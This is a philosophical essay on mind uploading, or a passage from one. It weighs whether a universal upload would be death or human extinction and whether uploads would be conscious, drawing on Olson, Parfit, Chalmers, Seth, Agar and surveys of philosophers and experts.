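Sauchelli's own approach starts from what we are and leaves aside what we value. Sauchelli assumes that "humanity", "we" and "us" all refer to the same beings, because we care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is our own. What would count as our extinction then depends on what we are. On the psychological view, we could survive without our bodies, but an event that broke everyone's chains of memory might destroy us even if it left every body unharmed. On animalism, no upload can be one of us, so the base case is our extinction.

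Strict animalism holds that each of us is essentially a member of *Homo sapiens*. This seems to imply that humanity could also end through evolution, because descendants who had become a new species could not be some of us. Sauchelli therefore considers a wider property, H, which a being has if it belongs to *Homo sapiens* or is another biological organism properly related to our species. The relation could include culture as well as ancestry. "H-animalism" holds that each of us is a living organism with H. A descendant species could count if it kept enough of what is typical of us, such as walking upright, using tools and having a language. An upload could not, however well it knew our culture, because it is not an organism. H-animalism puts the boundary in about the same place as the biologists' idea of pseudoextinction does. Sauchelli does not settle whether such an open-ended property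 can be what makes us what we are.

One of Sauchelli's examples is a problem even for the wider view. In it, the environment suddenly deteriorates, and people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with artificial parts. They keep the upper parts of their brains, or their nervous systems, and may later return to biological bodies. An H-animalist has to call this our extinction, because too little of the original organism's internal organisation continues for the organism to survive. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree, and says they would do better to adopt some version of the psychological view.

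They seem right about this case, but everyone in it still has living brain tissue. One could hold that these people survive and that uploads do not, because a mind like ours needs a biological nervous system. Sauchelli describes a version of the psychological view that includes this requirement, and doubts that our kind of consciousness is possible in digital form. If that doubt is correct, a real attempt at the base case might produce the no-experience variant instead. But the doubt can't settle the base case itself, where we stipulate that the uploads are conscious.

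Sauchelli's argument also depends on treating humanity as the sum of all of us. If humanity can instead outlast all its members, as it has outlasted everyone alive in 1850, an animalist could believe that uploading killed everyone and that humanity continued with new members who were not animals. Sauchelli mentions in a footnote that others treat humanity as an abstract entity and says that this would not substantially change the paper's main points, but it could reverse the verdict in the base case.

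### Surviving without being human

Steven Luper is an animalist with an unusually broad view of what we could become. In *Mortal Objects* (2022), he considers people who improve themselves so much that they are no longer recognisably human. He thinks it might be best to say that they have replaced themselves with superior creatures, and he counts this as the demise of humanity even though their aim was to improve. He wonders whether we could take pride in such creatures as our legacy, and whether good books and scientific research would serve as well. He is inclined to think that replacement cannot be good for us, because making something better than us does not make us better.

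Luper would presumably not expect to wake up as an upload. He thinks you are a human animal and would stay behind even if surgeons moved your living brain into another body, though he expects most readers to disagree. A scan moves even less of the animal, because it transfers only information.

But Luper also thinks that each of us is fundamentally a material object that can go on existing after it stops being a human organism. In the chapter *What We Can Become*, he says that our humanity is not essential to us and that, with technology far beyond our own, we could turn ourselves into very different creatures. On this view, unlike stricter forms of animalism, a woman could survive gradual uploading without remaining human, if surgeons replaced her body piece by piece and the result was still the same material object. If everyone did this, humanity would end without anyone dying. However,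 it is doubtful whether an object can survive the replacement of all its parts, and uploading by scan is not meant to preserve the object, since it only sends data to a new machine.

Luper denies that species are objects, and his account of how organisms belong together does not depend on intelligence. He describes one way of grouping organisms by whether they share ancestors and can reproduce with one another. Future humans grouped with us in this way might resemble us only in being able to have children with us. The group would include the victims of the Stupid Virus but not an uploaded Shakespeare scholar.

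### The Shakespeare Test

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist, offers a test that the scholar would pass. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (2022), an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he complains that people who think about humanity's long-term future usually neglect the obvious goal of keeping humanity human. He treats this as a moral principle that does not rest on any other.

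Hoel appeals partly to feeling. He describes the plaster casts at Pompeii of people holding hands and mothers sheltering their children, and says that their deaths move us because we recognise them as human. He also argues that our ethics would no longer clearly apply to creatures very unlike us. We know what is wrong with murdering a person, but he doubts that the idea applies to a digital mind that can copy itself endlessly. But if we can't judge inhuman futures, we can't call them horrors, as Hoel does with several of them.

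Hoel admits that "human" is a subjective word, and he proposes the Shakespeare Test to make it less so. A future civilisation passes if it still reflects aspects of Shakespeare's work and can still appreciate it. The uploads in the base case would pass easily at first, since they would remember being jealous and ambitious. After a thousand years without births or old age, *King Lear* might puzzle them. But Hoel does not think that abolishing death would be enough to make a civilisation fail, and he points out that many characters in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are immortal. His main worry about uploaded brains is that they may have no experiences, in which case he says they would appreciate Shakespeare no more than a wall with "I LOVE SHAKESPEARE!" painted on it.

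Hoel's essay ends by cheering for humans with ten fingers and ten toes, and for babies looking out of the portholes of space stations. If understanding *Othello* is enough, as in the Shakespeare Test, humanity survives in the base case, at least for a while. To insist on bodies and babies as well, Hoel has to rely on his claim that humanness is valuable in itself. Williams would say that it is valuable to us, and that we don't need anything more.

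### Voluntary extinction

Whether *Homo sapiens* went extinct does not depend on whether the last people consented to upload. If a historian discovered centuries later that someone had forged the last ten thousand consent forms, she would have uncovered a terrible crime, but the species would have had no living members either way. Consent is also irrelevant under Finneron-Burns's definition, which requires human bodies for humanity to survive. She says that her definition identifies extinctions "lamentable or otherwise", so calling the base case extinction does not commit anyone to regretting it.

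Languages can die in a similar way. Parents raise their children in the language that will help the children get jobs, and eventually the last speaker of the old language dies. The old language is dead even if nobody forced the parents to switch and their descendants are thriving. Someone who thinks humanity ends in the base case can say the same about humanity, without claiming that uploading killed anyone.

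Consent is a problem for Finneron-Burns's reason for caring about bodies. If human bodies matter because they matter to us, it seems that they would stop mattering once everybody had chosen to give theirs up. Some people in Williams's story resist the aliens, but the base case has no holdouts. The parents suggest an answer, since they may have loved the old language and hoped that other families would keep it alive. Someone could likewise want there always to be human beings and still prefer not to be one. If everyone felt that way, they would all upload and all be sorry that humanity had ended.

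## The view that uploading is death even when chosen

Olson argues in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that people who uploaded would not be alive afterwards. If he is right, they could not regret their choice. Transhumanists want to use technology to free people from disease, ageing and the other limits of a human body, and many of them hope to do it by uploading. The "central dogma" of the title is their assumption that technology could literally move a person from a human organism to a computer.

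Olson grants, for the sake of argument, that there could be conscious, intelligent people in computers. But he says it would not follow that any of us could become one of them, just as there might be gods even if no human being could ever turn into one.

### Why sending information does not move a person

His main argument runs:

1. Each of us is a material thing, made up entirely of matter.
2. A material thing cannot survive losing all its matter at once.
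3. Scanning a brain and running the results on a computer transfers information but no matter.
4. So the procedure cannot move any of us into a computer.

Olson's second premise allows for slow change and rules out only a complete break. Few atoms stay in a human body for long, but at any moment the body still has most of the atoms it had shortly before. You can't send a shoe or a dog by telegraph, however detailed the message, because the original stays behind and the recipient can only make another. If uploading worked, you could in principle send a person by telegraph or letter.

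Animalists will welcome this argument, but it doesn't require animalism. It also works if each of us is a brain, as a few philosophers think, because a scanner doesn't turn a brain into data either. The brain stays where it was, although destructive uploading leaves it in slices.

Transhumanists often reply that a person is a pattern, which a brain and a computer could share. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes when rushing past rocks. Olson suspects that this sounds plausible only because the word "pattern" is so vague. If a pattern is something many objects can share, as all copies of *Moby-Dick* share the same order of words, it can't change. Moving chairs from a square into a circle gives them a different pattern, but doesn't change the square pattern itself. People do change, even when they just fall asleep, so they can't be patterns in this sense. Goldwater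 (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, also argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have as many instances as a book has copies. He points out that the leading theories of personal identity assume that a mind is a particular, concrete thing.

Olson thinks the best defence of uploading is to reject the second premise. Some philosophers believe that objects stretch through time as roads stretch through space, and that any collection of stages makes up an object, however scattered the stages are. On this view, one object consists of you until midnight and your upload from then on. But another consists of you until midnight and a stranger afterwards, and that would not comfort anyone facing execution. So defenders of uploading have to show that your stages and the upload's belong to one person. Olson thinks this depends on whether you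 have a selfish reason to care what happens to the upload.

Olson treats the better-known objection from copying as a result of the same problem. If technicians ran your scan on two computers, both uploads would have an equal claim to be you, but you can't be two people. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that uploading raises no harder questions about identity than the transfers between bodies that philosophers have long discussed. Olson agrees that the copying puzzles arise for both, but he thinks both kinds of transfer fail because neither moves any matter.

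According to Olson, Schneider and Corabi argue in *Metaphysics of Uploading* that uploading would leave a gap in a person's existence, and that material things cannot have such gaps. With present methods the gap would be long. Olson says he can't follow their argument that gaps are impossible. If a watchmaker takes a watch apart and reassembles it a week later, most of us would call it the same watch. But the watchmaker uses the same cogs, which suggests that uploading's failure to preserve a person's matter is a bigger problem than the gap in time.

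### Whether a slower method would save anyone

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber defends the view that people could survive gradual uploading but not all-at-once uploading, a position Olson had doubted anyone would hold. A tree survives losing its leaves each winter, but if something replaced all its cells in an instant, the result would be a new tree. Weber attributes the difference to immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones.

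Weber illustrates this with an imaginary object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part is replaced per unit of time, after ten units 97 of the 100 parts are established, and they produce nearly all of the object's next state. At five replacements per unit the figure is 85, and at ten it is 70. If all 100 parts change at once, it is zero, and the old object no longer exists. Weber argues that slow replacement of neurons would leave a person with one brain that gradually turned into silicon, whereas a scan would destroy one brain and make another.

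This also answers Wiley and Koene's argument that either all the methods preserve the person or none do. They objected that if only some did, there would have to be a sharp cutoff or a range of unclear cases. Weber accepts this because the same is true of trees and cars. Schneider and Corabi are less hopeful about the gradual method, which they think faces the same problems as the instant one.

If Weber is right, the number of deaths in the base case depends on how the clinics upload people. Two worlds might have equally faithful and equally happy uploads, even though uploading had killed eight billion people in one and nobody in the other. Even the gradual method might only postpone the deaths. Weber's survivor has a silicon brain, a physical object in a particular place. If she later sent a copy of its contents to a data centre and wiped the original, she would be back in the situation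 Olson describes. Transhumanists look forward to travelling as easily as we send email, but on this reasoning every trip would kill the traveller.

### Deaths that nobody would notice

Suppose Olson is right and everyone uploads by scanning. Billions of people die, most of them expecting to wake up, and billions of new people come into existence who seem to remember being the people who died. The upload of a sixty-year-old woman seems to remember her wedding, and her husband's upload confirms every detail, but both uploads are a few minutes old and have never married anyone.

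Chalmers expects that if gradual uploading happens, most people will come to accept it as survival, because they won't believe that it is killing their friends and families. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, reports Schneider and Corabi's reply that friends and families would react the same way to a replica they couldn't distinguish from the original. In a mass uploading, anyone still hesitating would hear from millions of uploads that the procedure had worked. The uploads would be sincere, but they would say the same thing if the originals were dead. If uploading killed people, each death would therefore add to the apparent evidence in its favour, whereas doctors eventually notice when a medicine kills people and stop prescribing it.

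### Weir's dilemma

Weir argues that the usual case for uploading is incoherent even if Olson is wrong. He starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between two views of personal identity. On the intuitive view, whether some future person is you is an all-or-nothing fact beyond the facts about bodies and minds, perhaps because you have a soul. On the revisionary view, being the same person is just a matter of continuities, such as those of memory and character, which come in degrees. Parfit thought people were like nations in this respect. Whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before depends on how much continuity we require, and any answer is partly arbitrary.

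Transhumanists usually rely on the revisionary view to explain why an upload would be you. But they also promise that you will escape death and enjoy the future yourself, and Parfit argued that this kind of concern for one's own survival makes sense only on the intuitive view. Weir thinks that transhumanists are, roughly, promising survival in the intuitive sense while defending it only in the revisionary sense.

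Parfit's critics deny that the revisionary view has this consequence. Ernest Sosa imagines someone who values cubes and then learns that cubes are just six-sided solids with square faces. That person should start valuing such solids, not stop valuing cubes. Weir replies with someone who values amethyst for its magical power to prevent drunkenness, then learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. That person could reasonably lose interest. The dilemma depends on which of these two people we resemble when we look forward to being alive next year. Sosa's side is supported by the fact that people seem to care about their futures without any theory of what makes those futures theirs. But many of them would be dismayed to hear that there was no deeper fact about whether they would wake up tomorrow, as Weir's example suggests.

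Transhumanists could adopt the intuitive view instead, but they would need a reason to think that the deeper fact, or the soul, goes along with the data. Chalmers's argument from gradual uploading might supply one. Weir objects that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced with a Lego brick, but that this doesn't mean he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego, Chalmers's silicon parts do the work of the neurons they replace, but Weir says this helps only if we already assume that preserving the brain's function preserves the person.

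Weir concludes that a coherent transhumanism would attract fewer people, and that those it did attract would prefer modest changes. This makes the base case, in which everyone chooses to upload, less plausible as a prediction. If all eight billion people did so, many would probably base their hopes for uploading on one view of identity and their confidence that they would survive it on a different view.

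### Whether survival is what matters

Parfit's work also contains the strongest reply to Olson. Even if the upload isn't you, that person will have your memories, carry out your plans and love your children, and Parfit would say that this preserves what is worth caring about in survival. He argued for this with cases of doubling. If, on the psychological view, one upload is as good as ordinary survival, then adding a second upload on another computer can't make the outcome as bad as death. As Parfit asked, "how can a double success be a failure?" Yet neither upload can be the original person, because they have equal claims to be that person and are not each other. So the original person has ceased to exist but has lost nothing that matters.

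In the base case, we could therefore agree with Olson that everyone had died and still deny that it was a disaster. The memories, projects and friendships would go on. It would be correct to call the event a death, but we would learn little from that about how much anyone had lost.

But Parfit reaches this result partly by making ordinary survival less important. He wrote that his death seemed to disappear when he redescribed it as the end of certain connections between experiences. Weir points out that transhumanists can't easily say this, because they describe death as a great tragedy. Nick Bostrom has written of the moral urgency of saving the 150,000 people who die every day. People also have less reason to upload if they have little to fear in death.

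Olson answers by imagining that kidnappers scan his brain without damaging it and create an upload. They will torture either the upload or the man with his body, and they let him choose which. If uploading preserved what matters, he ought to be indifferent, at least from a selfish point of view. But he would much rather they tortured the upload. In another version, criminals secretly scan people in his neighbourhood at night and torture the uploads. He would find this much less worrying than the prospect of waking up in his own bed and being tortured himself.

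Most people would probably share these preferences, but in both of Olson's cases the original body survives. In the base case it doesn't, and the upload is the only candidate left. Olson considers whether an upload might have what matters only when no biological rival exists, but replies that no philosopher he knows of has held this view, because what matters between you and a future person should not depend on whether someone else exists. Parfit's argument from doubling relies on the same principle, so his defenders can't easily give it up.

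They could instead question the preference. Suppose you are about to upload destructively, and you learn that the technicians will torture the upload for a week. If she were no more to you than a stranger, you could pity her, but you would have no selfish reason to be afraid. I suspect many people would be terrified.

 That fear might be a habit left over from ordinary life, where whoever has your memories tomorrow is always you.

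Reactions to such stories also depend on how they are told. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* traces this worry to a 1970 paper by Bernard Williams, who predicted that readers would identify the person with the mind in one story and with the body in another. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. People who answer surveys about freezing bodies for later revival are not typical, but their answers show that Olson's reaction is not universal. Olson himself says he is not very confident about it and may be wrong about what is in his own interest.

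### How philosophers divide

In October and November 2020, 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited from around the world completed the PhilPapers Survey. One question read "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 54.23% of the 1,016 who gave an answer accepted or leaned towards death, 27.46% accepted or leaned towards survival, and 18.80% gave some other answer. The organisers put this question to a random sixth of respondents and let the rest choose whether to answer it. The random group's answers were split in much the same way, so letting the others choose does not seem to have distorted the result.

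Respondents were more hopeful about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, with 35.24% choosing survival and 40.06% death. Olson's argument applies equally to both machines, so something else must explain the difference. Unlike the base case, the uploading question did not stipulate that the digital emulation would be conscious, and some respondents may have doubted that it would be. It also did not specify whether the replacement was gradual. So the 54% can't all be counted as support for Olson. In the same survey, 43.65% favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 19.07% a biological one, so many philosophers who think uploading is death probably aren't animalists.

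A majority of philosophers can be wrong, and philosophers rarely settle a question by majority opinion. LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), which announces a paper by Lewis Ross, describes them as notoriously sceptical about deferring to one another. The survey is better evidence that the question is open than that the majority is right. A clinic that told clients they would certainly survive would be claiming to know something that most of the philosophers who answered did not believe.

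### Two people who choose to upload

Suppose that Olson is right, and that Ines and Tomas sign the same form and are uploaded by the same procedure. Ines believes that she will wake up in the computer. Tomas expects to die, and wants someone with his memories to exist afterwards and finish his work.

Ines has agreed to a procedure that kills her, but that is different from agreeing to die. A man who unknowingly drinks from a poisoned glass has agreed to drink what is in it, but not to be poisoned. If the clinic assured Ines that she would survive, she has not consented to her own death. If it told her that philosophers disagree about this, and she went ahead because she believed she would survive, she has at least accepted a risk of death, as patients do before heart surgery.

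However, everyone who uploaded by the same method would share the same outcome. If eight billion people each had an operation with a 5% death rate, about 400 million would die. If they all uploaded by one method instead, and there was a 5% chance that Olson was right about it, probably nobody would die, but there would be a 5% chance that everybody would. Ines can accept that gamble for herself, but it is less clear that billions of separate decisions like hers amount to a decision to accept it for everyone at once.

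Tomas's consent covers his death, but it is harder to say what kind of choice he has made. If he would still want to die even if a harmless scan could produce the same successor, the choice looks like suicide. If he would rather live alongside the upload, he accepts death only to create his successor, which is closer to self-sacrifice. But people who sacrifice themselves usually save someone who would otherwise die, whereas Tomas's successor does not exist yet and would lose nothing if he changed his mind.

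In that respect he is more like a woman who continues a pregnancy she knows will kill her because she wants the child to live. The comparison isn't perfect, because a child doesn't begin life with her mother's marriage, grudges and unfinished novel. Tomas's successor inherits his opinions along with his memories, so he wakes up knowing that Tomas is dead and that he is somebody new. Ines's successor is delighted when she wakes up because she mistakenly believes she has survived.

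Most real people who chose to upload would probably resemble Ines. The LessWrong post *study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload* quotes a study of 952 participants in which people who were anxious about death or condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading. That would be surprising if they thought uploading was a way of dying. Weir, who does not expect a replica to be him, says he would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles.

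### Death without extinction

At Bostrom's figure of 150,000 deaths a day, about 5.5 billion people die in a century, and humanity continues because others are born. Whether uploading kills people and whether it ends humanity are likewise separate questions, and every combination of answers is possible:

| | Uploads count as part of humanity | Uploads do not count |
|---|---|---|
| **People survive uploading** | Nobody dies and humanity continues | Nobody dies but humanity ends |
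| **Uploading kills people** | Everyone dies but humanity continues | Everyone dies and humanity ends |

If Olson's argument succeeds, a base case in which everyone uploads by scanning belongs in the bottom row. The argument doesn't determine which column it belongs in, because that depends on how we define humanity.

On Olson's view, the timing of the uploads could greatly change how much life people lost without changing whether the species died out. If everyone waited until their last week of life, each person would lose only a few days, but with no more children, *Homo sapiens* would still die out. If people instead went on having children and uploaded at forty, once the children could look after themselves, every generation would lose half its life, but the species could last indefinitely.

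## Whether uploads would have experiences, and how to choose in doubt

Olson grants that there could be conscious people in computers. If there couldn't, uploading would do far more damage than he supposes, because the memories and friendships would carry on with nobody to enjoy them.

"Consensual extinction" is one name for the scenario in which everyone freely uploads and the uploads feel nothing. The uploads might settle the galaxy and keep human customs such as birthday parties, but no one would experience any of it. Someone who cared only about preventing suffering might be satisfied with this outcome, because it would contain none, but almost everyone else would think it a terrible waste.

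In *The Precipice*, Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but permanently lacks most of its value, as a kind of existential catastrophe. He sorts these dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some want an enforced one, and most or all want a desired one. One of his examples of a desired dystopia is a world in which we deliberately replace ourselves with something much worse, such as machines that cannot feel, without realising that it is worse. Consensual extinction fits this description, although strictly people would want the dystopia only in advance, since there may be no one left to want anything once the last person has uploaded.

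Consent normally protects people because they know a good deal about their own interests and complain when something goes wrong. Neither safeguard works for uploading. Each person agrees to upload because she expects to have experiences afterwards, but her agreement can't give a computer experiences. If she is wrong, she will never find out, and her upload will recommend uploading to her friends. If everyone willingly makes this mistake, nobody will be left to object, whereas an enforced dystopia has dissidents who might one day overthrow it.

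### The fading-qualia argument

Chalmers divides theorists of consciousness into two main camps. Biological theorists think that only a biological system can be conscious. Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. We have no "consciousness meter" to settle the dispute. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but points out that nobody knows how neurons do it either.

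His main argument for functionalism concerns qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, restates it using Chalmers's Dave, who is watching a loud, colourful basketball game. The argument assumes that biological theorists are right, and tries to show that this leads somewhere absurd:

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon system organised exactly like Dave's brain, feels nothing.
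2. Now imagine a long series of cases between Dave and Robot. In each, one more neuron has given way to a silicon part that does the same job. Somewhere along the series, Dave's experience must disappear, either suddenly or gradually.
3. If it disappears suddenly, a single neuron makes the difference between a vivid experience and none at all. Chalmers thinks that such a break would be arbitrary and unlike anything else in nature.
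4. If it fades, there is someone halfway along, called Joe, who sees a tepid pink where Dave sees bright red, and hears the roaring crowd as a distant rumble. But Joe's brain is organised like Dave's, so he insists that the colours are dazzling, and he seems to believe it. He is rational and yet completely out of touch with his own experience.
5. Neither possibility is credible, so Robot is conscious after all.

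Chalmers concludes that consciousness depends on a system's causal organisation. He thinks it is like being a computer in this respect, since a simulated computer really is a computer, and unlike wetness, since a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. If he is right, an upload with the right organisation would be conscious whether it was made by replacing a brain neuron by neuron or by scanning the brain and running the result.

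The fourth step is the weakest. According to Mogensen, the philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe's ability to report on his own experience has broken down, so he is not a healthy person making an inexplicable mistake. Saying that nothing is wrong with Joe because he is organised like Dave assumes that only organisation matters. The objection is fair, but Joe remains almost as strange as before.

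Mogensen offers a way to avoid Joe's predicament. Perhaps nobody can say exactly how many neurons a system needs before its activity counts as brain activity, just as nobody can say exactly how many grains make a heap. If an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, there could be a stretch of the series in which it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that Dave's experience is still occurring. In that stretch, it would be indeterminate whether Joe was having Dave's vivid experience, but he would certainly be having no other, so he would not be having a faded one.

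To make this reply, Mogensen has to accept borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, consider impossible. In such a case there would be no fact about whether someone feels anything, which is hard to imagine. Mogensen thinks the reply's greatest weakness is its assumption that conscious activity involves the whole brain. Even so, Chalmers's argument depends on our finding certain possibilities incredible, and consciousness may well be incredible in some way.

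### The case for living bodies

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that the silicon neurons in the story could exist. Besides passing signals to one another, neurons seem to do some of their firing to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, and so help keep themselves alive. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, drifts freely through cell membranes, and a replacement would have to detect it in an impossibly large number of places. If the silicon parts can't do everything the neurons did, the partly replaced brain will work differently, and we have no reason to expect its consciousness to stay the same.

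Chalmers's argument is about exact functional duplicates, but an engineer would approximate a brain and stop when the result was good enough. The upload might be accurate enough to satisfy the woman's husband, and the upload herself if she has a self, but still leave out something that the woman's experience depended on.

Seth also gives a positive reason for thinking that experience depends on life. On the theory he favours, the brain constantly predicts the signals it receives and corrects its predictions. Many of those signals come from inside the body, and the brain predicts them mainly to control things like blood pressure. He suggests that emotions are how this regulation feels, which would explain why they feel good or bad. Perception in general may have evolved from the need to stay alive. Even single cells have that need, and they continually rebuild themselves, which no computer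 does.

An engineer could give the upload a simulated heart and blood pressure, but for Seth this would be like simulating rain, which doesn't make anything wet. A simulation is guaranteed to produce consciousness only if computation is enough for consciousness, which is the point in dispute.

Seth's theory plausibly explains why human experience has the character it has, but it is less clear that it shows what any experience must have. Fear may have evolved to keep bodies alive, but a brain in a failing body can also be frightened, and perhaps a system without a body could be too. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, complains that it is often unclear which property animals have and computers lack, or why it should matter. He distinguishes two kinds of biological view and finds neither entirely compelling.

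Block, who asks in the title of a 2026 paper whether only "meat machines" can be conscious, distinguishes a role from its realizer in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. Adding two numbers is a role, and electrical relays or gears can realize it. The realizer doesn't matter for arithmetic, but it might be crucial for consciousness. Block thinks a brain that wasn't carbon-based might be conscious if its mechanisms were similar to ours, whereas a program that performed the same computations by quite different mechanisms might not be. He also says that he has no strong evidence for a biological requirement, and that he considers it as plausible as the alternative.

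If Block is right, the choice of machine could matter more than the accuracy of the scan. Seth does not claim that conscious artefacts are impossible, and he likewise thinks they become more plausible as they become more like brains or living things. A cautious clinic might therefore build artificial neurons instead of running a program on ordinary processors, but it would still be guessing. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that both camps overestimate what the evidence shows, and that agnosticism is the only justifiable position. The evidence about consciousness comes from creatures that are both alive and organised in a particular way, so it is hard to see how it could show whether consciousness depends on being alive or on that organisation.

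### What experts and the public believe

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people, conducted in February and March 2025, about the prospects for conscious computer systems. Respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. The other 4 claimed no specific expertise. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle, and the most common answer was 100%. The median probability that anyone will ever create one was 73%.

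Respondents in favour thought that a brain is special because of its functions, and that a computer could perform them. Some appealed to gradual replacement, and others said they knew of no evidence that consciousness needs biology. The sceptics thought consciousness might need a biological substrate, or that computation was probably not enough for it. As a group, the respondents considered brain simulations the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, though they expected the first digital minds to be AI systems produced by machine learning.

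That is encouraging for uploaders, but Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. People who dismiss the idea seldom join research groups on it. Some respondents also pointed out that "possible" could mean logically possible or possible under our laws of nature, and only the latter would help someone who wants to upload.

Surveys of the public have more often measured expectations about AI than beliefs about emulated brains. Caviola and Saad cite a larger survey, by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which the median respondent among both AI researchers and the American public gave a 50% probability that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2050. *AI and Consciousness* reports that in a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. Someone could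 expect conscious AI and still doubt that a copy of her own brain would be conscious, but this would be odd, because if a machine designed from scratch can have experiences, one that closely follows a human brain seems more likely to have them.

*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* comes closer to uploading, but it measures whether its 1,007 participants morally approve of it. Approval was lowest among people who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their existence mattered. They may have doubted that a soul would transfer with the data, or objected to uploading even if it worked. Either way, it seems unlikely that all of them would volunteer, as the base case requires.

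### Why the uploads' word settles little

Asking the first uploads would not help, because a faithful upload would say it was conscious either way.

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, adds that an unconscious upload that claimed to be conscious need not be lying. If challenged, it would perform the machine equivalent of examining its own mind and become even more certain that it was conscious. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected only a minority of AI systems without experience to claim falsely and systematically to have it, but all faithful uploads without experience would do so.

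One might instead replace only a small part of a patient's brain and ask her whether anything feels different. Agar imagines surgeons replacing the part that does arithmetic, then asking her to multiply five by five and say whether it feels any different. She would probably say no, but this would be weak evidence that the implant has experiences, because it might be calculating the answer without any and sending it to the rest of her brain, which is still conscious. Agar compares her to someone with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies every forgotten name. Unlike that person, she doesn't know she has an assistant, so she never notices that her mind is shrinking.

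Chalmers thinks that once people with partly silicon brains are common, calling them zombies will seem like calling people of another ethnicity zombies. He is probably right about what people will believe. It would be monstrous to treat such a person as an object because of a philosophical doubt. It is kindest to assume that someone who has already uploaded has experiences, but that assumption is not necessarily safe for someone deciding whether to upload.

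Uploads could also run faster than brains, which is one attraction of uploading. Agar points out that much of what a brain does quickly, such as judging where to put a hand to catch a ball, it does without awareness, and he wonders whether consciousness is impossible above some speed. If it is, an upload might be conscious while running slowly in its first week, then lose its experiences when someone sped it up, and it would still report no change.

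### Agar's wager

Agar thinks this uncertainty is reason enough to refuse to upload. He calls his argument Searle's Wager, after the philosopher John Searle, who denied that a computer could understand anything merely by running a program. Searle imagined himself in a room, following an English rule book that told him which Chinese characters to hand out in reply to the ones he received. His answers would look like a native speaker's to people outside, but he would not understand Chinese. Agar asks us to accept only that Searle might be right.

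| | Uploads are conscious and you survive | Uploads feel nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **You upload destructively** | You live, with enhancements only a computer allows | You are dead, and a machine has replaced you |
| **You stay biological** | You live, with more modest enhancements | You live, with more modest enhancements |

Agar supposes that someone is 80% confident that computers can think. That would be enough to argue the point in a seminar, but he contends that the remaining 20% of doubt makes uploading irrational.

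Whether it does depends on how much better a successful uploaded life would be than a biological one. As an illustration, suppose death has a value of 0 and a good biological life a value of 1, and ignore the risk that Olson is right and a conscious upload would be somebody else. For someone 80% confident that an upload would be conscious, uploading has the higher expected value if a successful uploaded life is worth more than 1.25. Ray Kurzweil, whom Agar is answering, expects uploads to become millions of times more intelligent, and if he is right, 1.25 seems a low threshold.

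Agar replies that people don't value things in proportion to their size. Most of us would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although the average winnings are the same, because the first million buys most of what we want. He expects medicine to offer very long and healthy biological lives before anyone can upload, and thinks those lives will satisfy most of our desires too. Vast intelligence might even leave us worse off if it made us stop caring about our children.

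The philosopher Neil Levy raised two objections. In *Searle's Wager*, he argues that a rule against doing anything that might entail death would forbid far too much, since almost everything we do carries some risk of death. He also thinks uploading is less likely to be death than Agar supposes. His other objection, which John Danaher explains in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, is that Agar judges the benefits from the wrong standpoint. A million pounds means a great deal to most people but very little to a multimillionaire, and people who already had long lives and enhanced brains might similarly find the biological options dull and the digital ones exciting.

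Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) reports that Agar conceded Levy's point about tiny risks, so he had to show that this risk was large enough to worry about. He argued from modesty that if intelligent people with the same evidence and no ulterior motive disagree with you, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. Agar asks whether you would accept a bet that paid a small sum if your favourite philosophical theory was true and killed you if it was false. Danaher, who writes the blog, objects that this only restates the wager. He adds that the comparison is biased, because the reward Kurzweil offers is not small.

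Modesty can favour uploading as well. A follower of Searle who is dying of cancer should take seriously the possibility that Searle is wrong, and she has almost nothing to lose. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for such a patient. The wager therefore gives a healthy person with centuries ahead of her a good reason to wait, but it gives someone in a hospice little reason to. It makes it surprising that all eight billion people would upload, since they differ in how long they expect to live, how confident they are about consciousness and how much they like to gamble. But it doesn't show that only irrational people would upload, as Agar says.

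### Eight billion risks or one

The wager is framed as a private decision, but if uploads cannot feel because computers cannot feel, everyone who uploads shares the same outcome. They would also share one outcome if Olson were right.

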